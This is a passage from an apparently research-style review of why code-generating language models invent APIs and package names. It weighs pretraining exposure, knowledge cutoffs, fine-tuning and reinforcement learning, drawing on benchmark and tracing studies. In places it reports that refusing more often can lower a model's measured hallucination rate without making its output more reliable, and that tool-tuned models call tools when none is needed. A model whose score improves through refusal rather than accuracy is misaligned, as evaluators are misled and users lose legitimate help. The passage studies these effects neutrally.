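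A model can also guess a version number correctly. Six models with knowledge cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 named NumPy version 2.2.5, which was released in April 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extended the numbering pattern. However, they obtained several of the cutoffs by asking the models, and a developer can add newer text after pretraining, so some models may have learned the number. If they did guess, a study that counts only nonexistent versions will miss these guesses.

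### Outdated calls and invented ones

Much of the evidence on recency concerns outdated APIs, which need to be counted separately from invented ones. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each written for a specific library version and checked by running the solution. The best general-purpose models of the time solved 48 to 51 percent. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. It used the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

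The parameter was real, so this error is not an invention. It is not a cutoff effect either, because Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions from within most models' training periods. The models had probably seen several versions of each library and confused them. Documentation helped only partly, raising GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5 to 58.5 percent.

Invented imports are a minority even in libraries that change very quickly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 programs that models had written for LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks for building AI agents. They found 228 import errors:

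| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real component, wrong module path | 93 | 40.8% |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 | 12.3% |
| Deprecated import | 17 | 7.5% |
| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% |

Many of the wrong paths were once correct. For example, the programs imported `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, but LangChain's developers had moved it to a separate package. Other imports were invented, such as `OpenAIGym`, a class that OpenAI's library does not contain. Counting all 228 errors as hallucinations would make invention look about eight times as common as it was, and make LangChain's rapid change look like the main cause of invention.

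Stale memory explains almost none of the invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues compiled a list of 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI, and only 133 of them were among the 76,489 distinct names that the models invented.

### When documentation conflicts with memory

A model that has learned an old interface may keep using it even when the prompt describes a new one. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023. Of these, 97 were additions, 128 modified an existing function and 45 deprecated one. They tested 11 models with earlier cutoffs, from small open models to GPT-4o mini, and described each change in the prompt.

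When the models were given only a short description of the change, 74.64 percent of their programs used at least some of the new interface, and 42.55 percent of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 92.87 and 66.36 percent. The models had the most trouble with modified functions, where an older form they had learned conflicted with the prompt. Some failures involved real functions rather than invented ones. In one case, GPT-4o mini called NumPy's older function `unique`, which still exists, instead of the new `unique_values`.

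The models' work on newly added functions comes closest here to testing invention beyond the knowledge cutoff. In the best condition, the models had the documentation, reasoned step by step and checked their own code. They failed to use the new function in only 19 of 1,067 attempts. In 12 of those they wrote a function that does not exist, so the invention of whole functions had fallen to about 1 percent of attempts.

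Wrong parameters were more persistent. Across all three kinds of change, they caused 26.6 percent of the 781 failures in which a program used the new interface but didn't run. This category includes omitted parameters as well as made-up ones.

So models usually follow documentation that contradicts their memory, though less reliably for small changes to a familiar function. Ashik and colleagues put the documentation in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would decide to look for it.

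### Does popularity measure exposure in pretraining?

The number of times an API appears in The Stack v2 is close to the number in StarCoder2's training data, but it is only a stand-in for GPT-4o, whose training data is not public. Many studies have no such count and infer exposure from their results. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, found the fewest coding hallucinations in Python and suggested that models do worse on niche knowledge. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) reported better results on real-world tasks than on synthetic ones and attributed this to API patterns that are common in training data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study measured how common the material was in training data.

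Comparisons between programming languages show the risk of this reasoning. Spracklen and colleagues found a lower rate of invented packages in Python (15.8 percent) than in JavaScript (21.3 percent). Churilov found the reverse for all five newer models, with Python's rate 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher. The relative popularity of these two widely used languages is very unlikely to have changed enough to explain the reversal.

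The size of a registry also affects the measured rate. Spracklen and colleagues counted 5.1 million packages on npm and 573,000 on PyPI, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely than a made-up Python name to match an existing package and pass a registry check. Differences between languages are therefore weak evidence about training data. Registry size doesn't explain why the order reversed, though, because npm was already much larger in the earlier study.

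The most serious problem is that popular libraries probably also dominate the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Developers need many programming tasks with tests, and public repositories and forums are an obvious source. Wang and colleagues selected tasks from Stack Overflow specifically to keep common libraries from dominating, yet the data-analysis library pandas still appeared in 142 of the 1,000 tasks, while 262 of the 267 libraries appeared in at most 26 each. A developer who took reinforcement learning tasks from Stack Overflow without balancing them would get an even more uneven set.

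An agent may therefore call pandas correctly because it saw pandas often in pretraining, because it learned from error messages during reinforcement learning, or both. It gets little of either kind of training with a rare library. In a model that has had agentic reinforcement learning, the popularity gradient combines the two effects, so attributing all of it to pretraining overstates that stage's role.

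StarCoder2-15B avoids this problem because it had no reinforcement learning. Its results show that pretraining alone can produce a steep gradient, but not how much of a current agent's gradient comes from pretraining. Comparing it with GPT-4o doesn't help, because the two models differ in size, data and every later stage of training. A better test would compare libraries that are equally common in the pretraining corpus but differ in how often they appear in reinforcement learning tasks. None of these studies makes that comparison.

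### A gap does not force a guess

Even a perfect measure of exposure would explain only part of the error rate, because exposure affects how often the model has a gap (g in the formula above) but doesn't determine how often it then guesses (e).

CloudAPIBench is a good measure of gaps, but it can't measure e because its tasks leave the model almost no alternative to guessing. Each script stops where the call should begin, and Jain and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to output only the call, so the results don't show what an agent would do about a gap.

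A model's token probabilities also reflect some of the gaps in its knowledge. Jain and colleagues found that the lowest probability a model gave to any token in a function's name was a good indicator of whether the call was valid. They built a system that fetched documentation if this probability was below 0.8 or the function was missing from an index of real APIs. With GPT-4o, it fetched documentation for 50.56 percent of rare APIs and 3.41 percent of common ones. The share of calls to rare APIs that were valid rose from 38.58 to 55.43 percent, even with the unreliable search tool described earlier.

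Spracklen and colleagues found something similar for packages. They showed four models a mixture of real names and names the models had invented, and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four models answered correctly more than 75 percent of the time. These models could often identify an invented name after writing it, so better use of information they already had could have prevented some of the errors.

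Requests for things that don't exist separate guessing from exposure more clearly. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 such prompts, some involving nonexistent packages. No model can have learned the correct form of something that doesn't exist, so that knowledge was missing for every prompt, but the models' responses still varied a lot. Eleven prompts fooled all 17 models and ten fooled none, and stronger models hedged more often. The hallucination rate also differed by 21 percentage points between prompts framed as documentation and prompts framed as questions, and exposure can't explain a difference that comes from rewording the request.

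Later training can also change the rate without changing the pretraining data. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on answers from their earlier tests, leaving out those with invented packages. Its invention rate fell from 16.14 to 2.66 percent. The fine-tuning may have taught it more real names or taught it to stick to names it already knew. The second explanation fits their finding that models which named fewer distinct packages also invented fewer. But the fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a standard programming test from 51.4 to 25.3 percent.

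Evidence from knowledge cutoffs has the same limitation. If a library adds a function after all of a model's training has ended, the training data won't include that function, whatever happened in reinforcement learning. An agent that learned to guess at unfamiliar functions and one that learned to look them up will both invent more calls to functions released after the cutoff than to older ones, but the agent that guesses will invent calls much more often.

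### Results that would count against pretraining

If gaps left by pretraining are the main cause, models should rarely invent calls to APIs that appeared thousands of times in their pretraining data. An equally high error rate for common and rare APIs would be hard to reconcile with this. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found nearly that pattern in medical coding. When models assigned codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, the correlation between how often they invented a code and how common the concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries was only −0.04.

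A frequency explanation could still hold for medical codes, even though the medical results show almost no gradient. Discharge summaries describe conditions in words, so a common disease may have a code number that rarely appears in pretraining text. For APIs, programmers write the same name that the model has to produce, so a count in public code is a better measure of how often the name appears in pretraining text. The API results also show a strong gradient.

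If a base model reliably called a function correctly but its reinforcement-learned version invented a replacement, that would be more direct evidence of damage from later training. Pretraining would have supplied the knowledge, and a later stage would have overridden it or made it harder to use. It would also count against pretraining as the cause if two versions of a model recalled the same APIs from memory, but one invented far more calls when both had documentation.

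## Tracing invented names back to training text

Frequency counts only cover APIs that exist, but a researcher can also search the training text for an invented name. If the name appears there, the model may have copied it. Otherwise, the model either made up the name or learned it from text that wasn't searched.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, traced several kinds of false statement this way and sorted them into three types:

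- Type A: the pretraining data contains the correct fact, but the model still gets it wrong.
- Type B: the data contains an incorrect fact, or a correct one that the model has taken out of context.
- Type C: the data contains neither, and the model has overgeneralised from other text.

An error can be both type A and type B, because a corpus can contain both true and false statements about the same thing. For invented APIs, type B means that the wrong name came from pretraining, and type C means that the model made it up. The scheme has no type for a name learned after pretraining, so someone who searched only the pretraining text would count that name as type C.

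### Package names found in pretraining text

Ravichander and colleagues gave models 1,085 programming questions from Stack Overflow, extracted every package that the answers imported and looked it up on PyPI. For eight models, they then searched a public corpus for the names that weren't on PyPI. Only OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had a public training corpus, Dolma. For the others, they used substitutes for the training data: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, for Meta's Llama models and OpenWebText, another public web collection, for OpenAI's GPT models.

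| Model | Corpus searched | Missing names found there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma (its own) | 28 of 73 | 38.36% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43.40% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 44.83% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 50.82% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60.00% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42.11% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52.00% |

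Ravichander and colleagues also read the matching documents for five names from each model. Some names were local modules. A programmer can write `import helpers` when a file called `helpers.py` is in the same folder, even if no package has that name. Other names belonged to packages that PyPI lists under a different name, to deprecated packages, to classes or functions inside another package, or to programs in another language. The researchers don't say how common each context was. In most of these contexts the original text was correct, so removing every error from the corpus would still leave those names in it.

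### How much a match proves

Several of the names in the study are not invented. `rest_framework` is the correct import for a package that PyPI lists as `djangorestframework`, and `win32com` comes with the package `pywin32`. `geometry_msgs` is part of the Robot Operating System, which has its own distribution channels. `your_module` is a placeholder for the user to fill in. Names like these are especially likely to appear in training text, so the share of truly invented names found there is probably lower than the table's figure.

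The samples are also small. The 72.41 percent for Llama-3-70B comes from 29 names, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 54 to 85 percent. For OLMo the interval is about 28 to 50 percent. For every model except OLMo, a match shows only that the name was on the public web, since nobody outside Meta and OpenAI knows exactly what those models were trained on.

A more basic problem is that the study has no control rate, because Ravichander and colleagues did not search for plausible names that no model had invented. Some matches could be chance, since the corpus is very large and at least one invented name, Llama-2-13B's `container`, is a common word. In another of their tasks, models added unsupported terms when simplifying a text, and 65.3 percent of the terms they could check also occurred in pretraining data. If 35 percent of made-up control names of similar length and wording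 also appeared in Dolma, OLMo's 38.36 percent would be almost no evidence of copying.

Even a name that beats such a control may not have come from the matching documents. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the Pythia models' predictions with what followed the same strings in their public training data. The two agreed almost perfectly for only about 20 percent of the sampled strings. Agreement was poor for common strings with many different continuations, which presumably include `import` at the start of a line. How often a name follows `import` in the training data is therefore an unreliable guide to how often a model will write it. To show that a document caused an invention, researchers would have to retrain the model without that document, and Ravichander and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work.

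The 45 of OLMo's 73 names that did not turn up in Dolma are more informative, because OLMo can't have copied them from there, at least not in the form it wrote them. But Ravichander and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version of OLMo, so some of the 45 could have come from the tuning data.

### Where invented names come from

Spracklen and colleagues compared a much larger set of invented names with lists of real ones, but they did not search a corpus. They gave 16 models 19,200 prompts in each language, although two of the models worked only in Python. Half the prompts came from Stack Overflow and a language model wrote the other half. To avoid mistaking import names for package names, they took names from install commands and asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task.

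The tests by Spracklen and colleagues produced 2.23 million package mentions, of which 19.7 percent were missing from registry lists of January 2024. The invented mentions included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open models. These rates partly reflect pressure to guess, because when the researchers asked which packages would help with a task, they told the model to begin its answer with a package name. A model that knew of no suitable package had no accepted way to say so.

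They looked for the origin of the 76,489 different names that the models invented for Python:

- 13.4 percent were within two characters of a real Python package, as a typo would be, while 48.6 percent were at least six characters away from any.
- 8.7 percent were real JavaScript packages, and under 1 percent were real packages in eight other registries.

Even if these groups don't overlap, they and the few deleted packages cover less than a quarter of the names. The JavaScript figure is an upper bound on confusion between languages, since some invented names will match one of npm's many packages by chance. The analysis did not test for local modules or for classes inside other packages, so it can't show which names models took from those contexts and which they assembled themselves.

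Of the invented names, 81 percent were each produced by only one of the 16 models. The models included three from OpenAI, four versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek, and Spracklen and colleagues presume that models in the same family shared training data. If the models had mostly copied invented names from training text, those trained on the same text should have had more of these names in common.

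Part of that 81 percent is chance. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 39 percent of the names never came back, and a name that the same model doesn't repeat is unlikely to appear in another model. But 43 percent came back all ten times, so many inventions are a stable product of one model's weights. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't reduce invention, which suggests that the invented name is often the model's most probable output.

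### Names that several models invent

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers. In the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with open weights, had a rate of 4.80 percent, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed.

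The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were under 5 percent of the 2,282 different names in the study but 42 percent of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). For each pair of models, Churilov also divided the number of invented names they shared by the number that either produced, and the average was 0.219. So the models share a small core of names that they all repeat often, but most of their other invented names differ.

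Churilov suggests two reasons for the core, one of which is shared training data. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and every model developer collects much the same public text. For example, the classifier in *Names Can Hurt* flagged `pil` 36 times, more than any other registered lookalike. Programmers import the image library Pillow under the name `PIL`, so that name appears in a lot of correct code in the training data.

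The other reason is shared naming conventions. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` in the same program as the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. The invented name follows the pattern of the real one, so two models that have learned the pattern could both produce it even if it never appeared in their training text. Four of the 104 names fit both explanations. They are modules such as `@ember/service`, which the web framework Ember ships only inside its main package. Ordinary Ember code imports them by these names, and the models treat them as packages to install.

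A third possibility is that models learn invented names from each other. A developer may train a model on answers from another company's model, and the public web now contains a lot of code that models wrote. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had by far the highest overlap, 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. One may have learned from the other, or both from a third model, but Churilov can't distinguish this from similar training data or similar naming habits. DeepSeek may also have switched to a newer model during the test. Dated text would help identify where a name came from, since a name found in web pages from 2019 didn't originate in a chatbot. It may have if it first appears in web pages after an earlier model began producing it.

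The prompts could also explain some of the overlap, because all five models answered the same ones. One of Spracklen and colleagues' prompts asks for code that uses "the Fuzzy Self-Tuning PSO algorithm", and several models could easily form the same package name from those words.

The overlap gives some evidence about later training too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same developer, but their overlap was 0.176, almost the lowest of any pair. If each developer's reinforcement learning were the main source of invented names, these two models should share more of them than models from different companies do. The 104 common names appear in models from four developers, so public text or common naming patterns are a more likely source than any one company's training environments. However, post-training at all four companies did not remove these names.

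Churilov did not search a corpus for the names. Searching Dolma for the 104 shared names and for the names that only one model invented would supply the comparison that *HALOGEN* lacks. If the shared names come from training text, they should appear much more often than the others, provided that the two groups are similar in length and wording.

### Searching the data from later stages

A search that covers post-training data can help show in which training stage a name appeared. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for Ai2's OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, it covers 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training.

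The system indexes this text by sorting every position alphabetically by what follows it. It can then find the longest passage that matches the model's answer from a given word onwards with one lookup. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about four and a half seconds. Because the system filters matches by length and rarity, it could discard a short package name, so a researcher tracing invented APIs would do better to query the index for the name directly.

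Post-training text makes up only about one token in 2,900 of the training data, so a chance match there is much less likely than in pretraining text. If an invented package name appeared only in the fine-tuning examples, that would be a strong lead. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues traced a line of arithmetic in a model's answer to the post-training data. Their case studies don't include invented packages, and they warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

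Matches in preference data need extra care, because training discouraged an invented name if it appears in the rejected answer of a pair. Ai2 publishes both answers in each pair for its newer model, Olmo 3, so a researcher can check which one contains the name.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to trace

Developers seldom release rollouts, the practice attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one of the most open model families, says its supervised fine-tuning data includes full reasoning traces but describes its reinforcement learning data as prompts. If a model invents a package name in a rollout and the reward reinforces it, the name may not appear in any published text.

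Models can learn false facts from their own rewarded reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them only for correct final answers. They then collected false statements from the reasoning in rewarded rollouts and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had become more likely to choose them. Recall of these statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions not used in training, so the change came from training on those rollouts and not from a general shift in the model. Recall rose just as much for statements that the model had retracted before giving its answer.

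The experiment tested facts, not APIs, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The model had also made each statement before any reward reinforced it, so the reward amplified errors that were already possible. But the effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where few rollouts succeeded, so each success had a larger influence on the weights. If the same holds for code, reinforcement learning would entrench invented names mostly for rare APIs that pretraining covered badly, and the resulting errors would look much like those caused by a knowledge gap alone.

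Saving the rollouts would make them searchable, but the ones responsible would still be hard to find. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with a few worked examples and then by giving extra reward to some of the rollouts that contained the reply. The boosted rollouts were clearly a cause of the behavior. In an earlier, closely matched set of three runs, retraining without them lowered the rate of the reply by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

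Retraining for every suspect rollout takes too much compute, so researchers estimate influence from gradients, the changes each piece of training data would make to the weights. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that used such estimates to trace a model's social reasoning to individual documents. The estimates worked badly in Nautiyal's tests on reinforcement learning. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the reply being traced, did as well as or better than the best method in two of three runs. Results for individual rollouts changed from run to run. Nautiyal's logs also contained only hashes of the rollouts (short codes that can't be turned back into text), so the tests on individual rollouts had to use newly generated ones.

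Removing a rollout also changes later training data, because it changes the model's weights and therefore the attempts it makes afterwards, as *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper tested influence estimates on simulated walking robots over two rounds of training. The estimates correlated at only about 0.2 with the results of actual retraining, and accounting for the changed attempts hardly improved the correlation.

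A simpler check for an invented API would be to give the same prompts to the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning and measure how often it produces the name. If it does so as often as the final model, reinforcement learning is not needed to explain the invention.

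## Comparing models that share the same pretraining

A same-base comparison tests models that share one pretraining run and differ only in later training, such as a model and the checkpoint saved just before its reinforcement learning. If one model invents more APIs than the other, pretraining alone can't explain the difference. Pretraining may still explain the errors that both models make.

A same-base comparison covers only the training after the two models diverged. Fine-tuning can also change what a model knows, by teaching it real names or making it forget some. In the formula above, a lower rate of invention after fine-tuning could therefore come from a smaller gap in knowledge (g), less guessing (e) or both. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to test what each model knows.

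### What can distort the comparison

Base models need different prompts because they continue text and haven't learned to answer requests. A base model asked for a script that connects to a database may write more questions of the same kind. Researchers therefore usually give it a few worked examples or an unfinished file, as in the tests of StarCoder2. An instruction-tuned model may handle that format worse than its usual one, so the prompt format can produce a difference between the models. Testing both models with both formats would show how large this effect is.

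The software that reads a model's output can also hide a behaviour completely. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes a test program that found no tool calls in a small model's eight answers, although a stricter check had found correct behaviour in all eight. The program deleted the special markers around each call before looking for them. A base model and its fine-tuned version often mark their calls differently, so such a fault could affect only one of them.

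Measuring invented package names per answer instead of per package mention can reverse a ranking of models. Among the five models in Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names per package mention (5.02 percent) but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name (2.15 percent). It declined or returned no usable code for 31.51 percent of the prompts, compared with 1.27 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusals contain no package names, so they lower the rate per answer and leave the rate per mention unchanged. Training that makes a model refuse more often, or name fewer packages in each answer, can therefore lower the rate per answer even if the names are no more reliable.

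*Refusing the Impossible* guards against this problem by counting refusals separately and including requests that the model should accept. The 17 models it tested wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so the models with low hallucination rates had not learned to refuse everything.

Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they answer. In the same study, MiniMax-M3 used all 16,384 of its allotted tokens on 28 of 361 prompts without producing an answer. With a limit eight times as large, it finished 23 of those 28. The study counted the unfinished answers as hallucinations, which added about five percentage points to the model's rate. Someone comparing a model before and after reasoning training could easily mistake the effect of such a limit for an effect of the training.

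Training after pretraining often combines several methods, and readers may not be able to tell from a model's name which ones its developer used. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning on factual questions. One pair was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, but several other pairs used "R1-Distill" models, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text generated by its model R1. The R1-Distill models learned to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, so their results measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

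This comparison needs models with the same base, not just the same size. In *Refusing the Impossible*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68 percent of the impossible requests and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37 percent. A model that can reason at length therefore isn't necessarily cautious, but we can't attribute the gap to reasoning training, because Qwen2.5-Coder is also a specialist code model.

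### Three relatives of Llama 3.1 70B

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison of invented packages across models with the same base. It tested 11 models on 13 coding tasks, such as connecting to the database ArangoDB or running a report in the IBM tool Query/400. Each model answered seven phrasings of each task five times, giving 455 answers per language. Three of the models descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the percentage of answers that imported at least one invented package.

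| Model | Later training | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta's own, if any | 24.40 | 18.02 | 25.93 |
| Nemotron | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4.84 |
| Dracarys | Fine-tuning for code | 20.44 | 15.38 | 2.42 |

NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct* (2024), describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model. A separate reward model scored the answers, with the aim of making them more helpful. This is preference training, not agentic reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's card for Dracarys, *Dracarys-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct*, describes a version of the same Meta model that Abacus.AI fine-tuned for coding. The card lists the training data as unknown.

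It is less clear which model the top row describes. Meta (2024) released Llama 3.1 70B in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and Krishna and colleagues' label could refer to either. They list its score on the programming test HumanEval as 80.5 percent, close to Nemotron's 83.5, which suggests they used the instruction-tuned version. If they tested the pretrained version, the comparison also includes the effects of all of Meta's later training, and some of the errors may come from giving the model requests it wasn't trained to answer.

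Llama-3.1-70B and its two descendants, Dracarys and Nemotron, share the same pretraining. In Python, Llama-3.1-70B imported an invented package in 118 answers and Dracarys in 11. Taken at face value, these counts mean that training after pretraining can change the rate about tenfold. The rate fell in both descendants, so these results don't support the idea that later training generally makes models invent more packages. General programming skill doesn't explain Nemotron's low rates, because its HumanEval score is very close to Llama-3.1-70B's.

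Krishna and colleagues chose models that varied in size, developer and purpose, and mainly compared large models with small ones and coding models with general ones. They did not design the study to test what causes invention. It used only 13 tasks, each contributing 35 answers per language, so the gap of 107 Python answers between Llama-3.1-70B and Dracarys could come from as few as four tasks. Llama-3.1-70B also did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in Python (25.93 against 5.49 percent) and JavaScript (24.40 against 11.43), although larger models generally did better. Something unusual may have raised the 70B model's rate, which would exaggerate the improvement in its descendants.

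Nemotron might also invent fewer packages because it imports fewer, since an answer without imports counts as free of inventions. Krishna and colleagues don't report how many packages each model imported. For fewer imports to be the whole explanation, Nemotron would have had to import packages in about a hundredth as many JavaScript answers as Llama did, which is hard to believe for tasks like connecting to a database. But it may have kept to a few well-known packages, or written some of its code in a form that the search for imports missed. Nemotron invented a package in only one of 455 Rust answers, which is suspiciously few given that GPT-4o did so in 50. Counting the imports would help settle the question.

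Dracarys seems to have changed in a narrower way. Its rate fell by 91 percent in Python but only by about 15 percent in the other two languages, whereas a general reluctance to guess should have lowered all three rates by a similar factor. The fine-tuning may have taught the model Python packages, or the habit of using familiar ones, but this can't be checked while the training data is unknown.

### Fine-tuning on answers without invented packages

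The fine-tuning experiment by Spracklen and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because they trained each model themselves and tested it before and after. They trained DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, and also tried two remedies that leave the weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of package mentions that were invented, then the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
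|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, original model | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| With relevant package names in the prompt | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| After checking its own answers | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| HumanEval, original model | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| HumanEval, after fine-tuning | 25.3 | 16.4 |

The training set contained 560,000 filtered answers from the main experiment. No single model had produced that many, so each model presumably learned partly from the others' answers, possibly including GPT-4's. Each example paired a program or a question with a list of packages. Long training to write such lists may be why DeepSeek Coder lost half of its HumanEval score, though Spracklen and colleagues did not test this.

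Later training can therefore prevent many of the errors left by pretraining, either by teaching the model real names or by making it stick to familiar ones. The other remedies are only weak evidence of which of these effects mattered more. Adding package names to the prompt, which supplies knowledge directly, halved CodeLlama's rate of invented names but cut DeepSeek Coder's by only a quarter, perhaps because the five suggestions added to each prompt often left out the package the model needed. In the self-check, the model judged each name it had given and tried again if it rejected one, up to five times. CodeLlama accepted almost every name, so its rate hardly changed. DeepSeek Coder could often recognise its invented names, but its rate still fell by only a fifth.

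Preventing invented names does not require retraining. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model while it writes an installation command, so that it can only choose tokens that lead to a name on a list of real packages. This reduced invented packages to zero in all five models tested, added at most 0.3 seconds per answer and did not lower HumanEval scores. Such a filter can change how often invented names reach the user without changing the weights, so a same-base comparison must also keep filtering the same.

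### Pretraining and the readiness to call tools

Santillana's main comparison reverses the usual design by varying the pretraining. It uses two small Spanish-language models for computer security, VectraYX-600M and VectraYX-1B, named for their approximate parameter counts. They share a network design and a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. About 65 percent of the smaller model's training text was code or technical writing, and roughly 0.1 percent was instruction examples, including tool calls. The larger model learned mostly from web pages and then had a separate training phase of about 6 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from tool-use examples.

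Despite that extra phase, the larger model almost never called a tool. On 166 new requests that required one of five listed tools, the smaller model began a tool call every time, while the larger model did so once. An older test had scored the two almost equally, at 0.660 and 0.650, because it gave credit for any answer that contained the right tool's name.

To find out when this difference arose, Santillana examined 38 saved checkpoints, 15 from the smaller model and 23 from the larger, and measured the probability that each would begin its answer with the token that opens a tool call. In the smaller model, the probability was already 0.86 after 1,000 training steps and stayed above 0.99 from step 10,000. In the larger model, it fell from 0.43 to less than one in a million within 12,000 steps, while the model was training on a mixture of 90 percent prose and 5 percent code. The initial 0.43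 reflected memorisation, because the few calls the model produced at that point were exact copies of training examples.

The pretraining mix therefore appears to set how readily a model calls tools by default, but later training can override that default with little compute. After targeted fine-tuning that took 3.3 hours on one graphics processor, the larger model went from making almost no calls to beginning a call on all 166 requests. The versions before and after fine-tuning share the same pretraining.

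Both models also called tools when they shouldn't have. On general security questions that needed no tool, the smaller model answered without a call 35 percent of the time and the repaired larger model 60 percent. When the question merely mentioned a shell command or the catalogue number of a software vulnerability, the figures dropped to 9 and 17 percent. The unrepaired larger model passed 56 percent of such questions, but only because it hardly ever called a tool.

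Fine-tuning the smaller model on tool use raised the share of tool requests it handled correctly from 42.8 to 54.8 percent, but it then called a tool on 70 of the 72 questions that needed none. Almost every answer in its tool examples was a call, so it learned little from them about when not to call one. Fine-tuning on similar examples could create the same habit in a coding agent before any reinforcement learning begins. However, an unnecessary call to a listed tool is not an invented API, so these results are evidence of how readily the model acts and only indirect evidence of how readily it guesses.

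Santillana describes the comparison as a natural experiment because the models also differ in size, amount of training text, order of training and hardware. Most of these differences should have favoured the larger model, which makes the training mix the leading explanation but doesn't prove it. The smaller model's training stopped at 64 percent of its planned length. No earlier checkpoints of the larger model survive to show how its initial readiness arose. The original repaired model was also lost, so the results come from a second run of the same recipe.

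Santillana also fine-tuned the larger model twice with the same recipe, changing only the random order of the examples. Forty percent of the way through the planned training, one run answered 39 percent of the no-tool questions without a call and the other answered 57 percent. That gap was as large as the apparent effect of switching to a more varied set of training examples. Researchers who train only one model per condition can easily mistake such variation for an effect of the training method.

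### Open model families as test material

The ideal study would give the same API tasks to a base model, its fine-tuned version and its version trained with reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done this for a fully open model family.

*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) comes close to testing this question, though in a narrow field. It compared models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after a further stage of reinforcement learning, on the task of writing formal versions of regulations. It counted every class or function in the output that was missing from the reference answer. After reinforcement learning, the average fell from 21.6 to 18.6 per output, and the median from 15 to 14. The reduction was statistically significant across 68 test regulations.

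This is modest evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce invention when the reward discourages it. The measure counts not only invented APIs but also real functions that the reference answer doesn't use. A model that wrote shorter outputs would score better without becoming more reliable.

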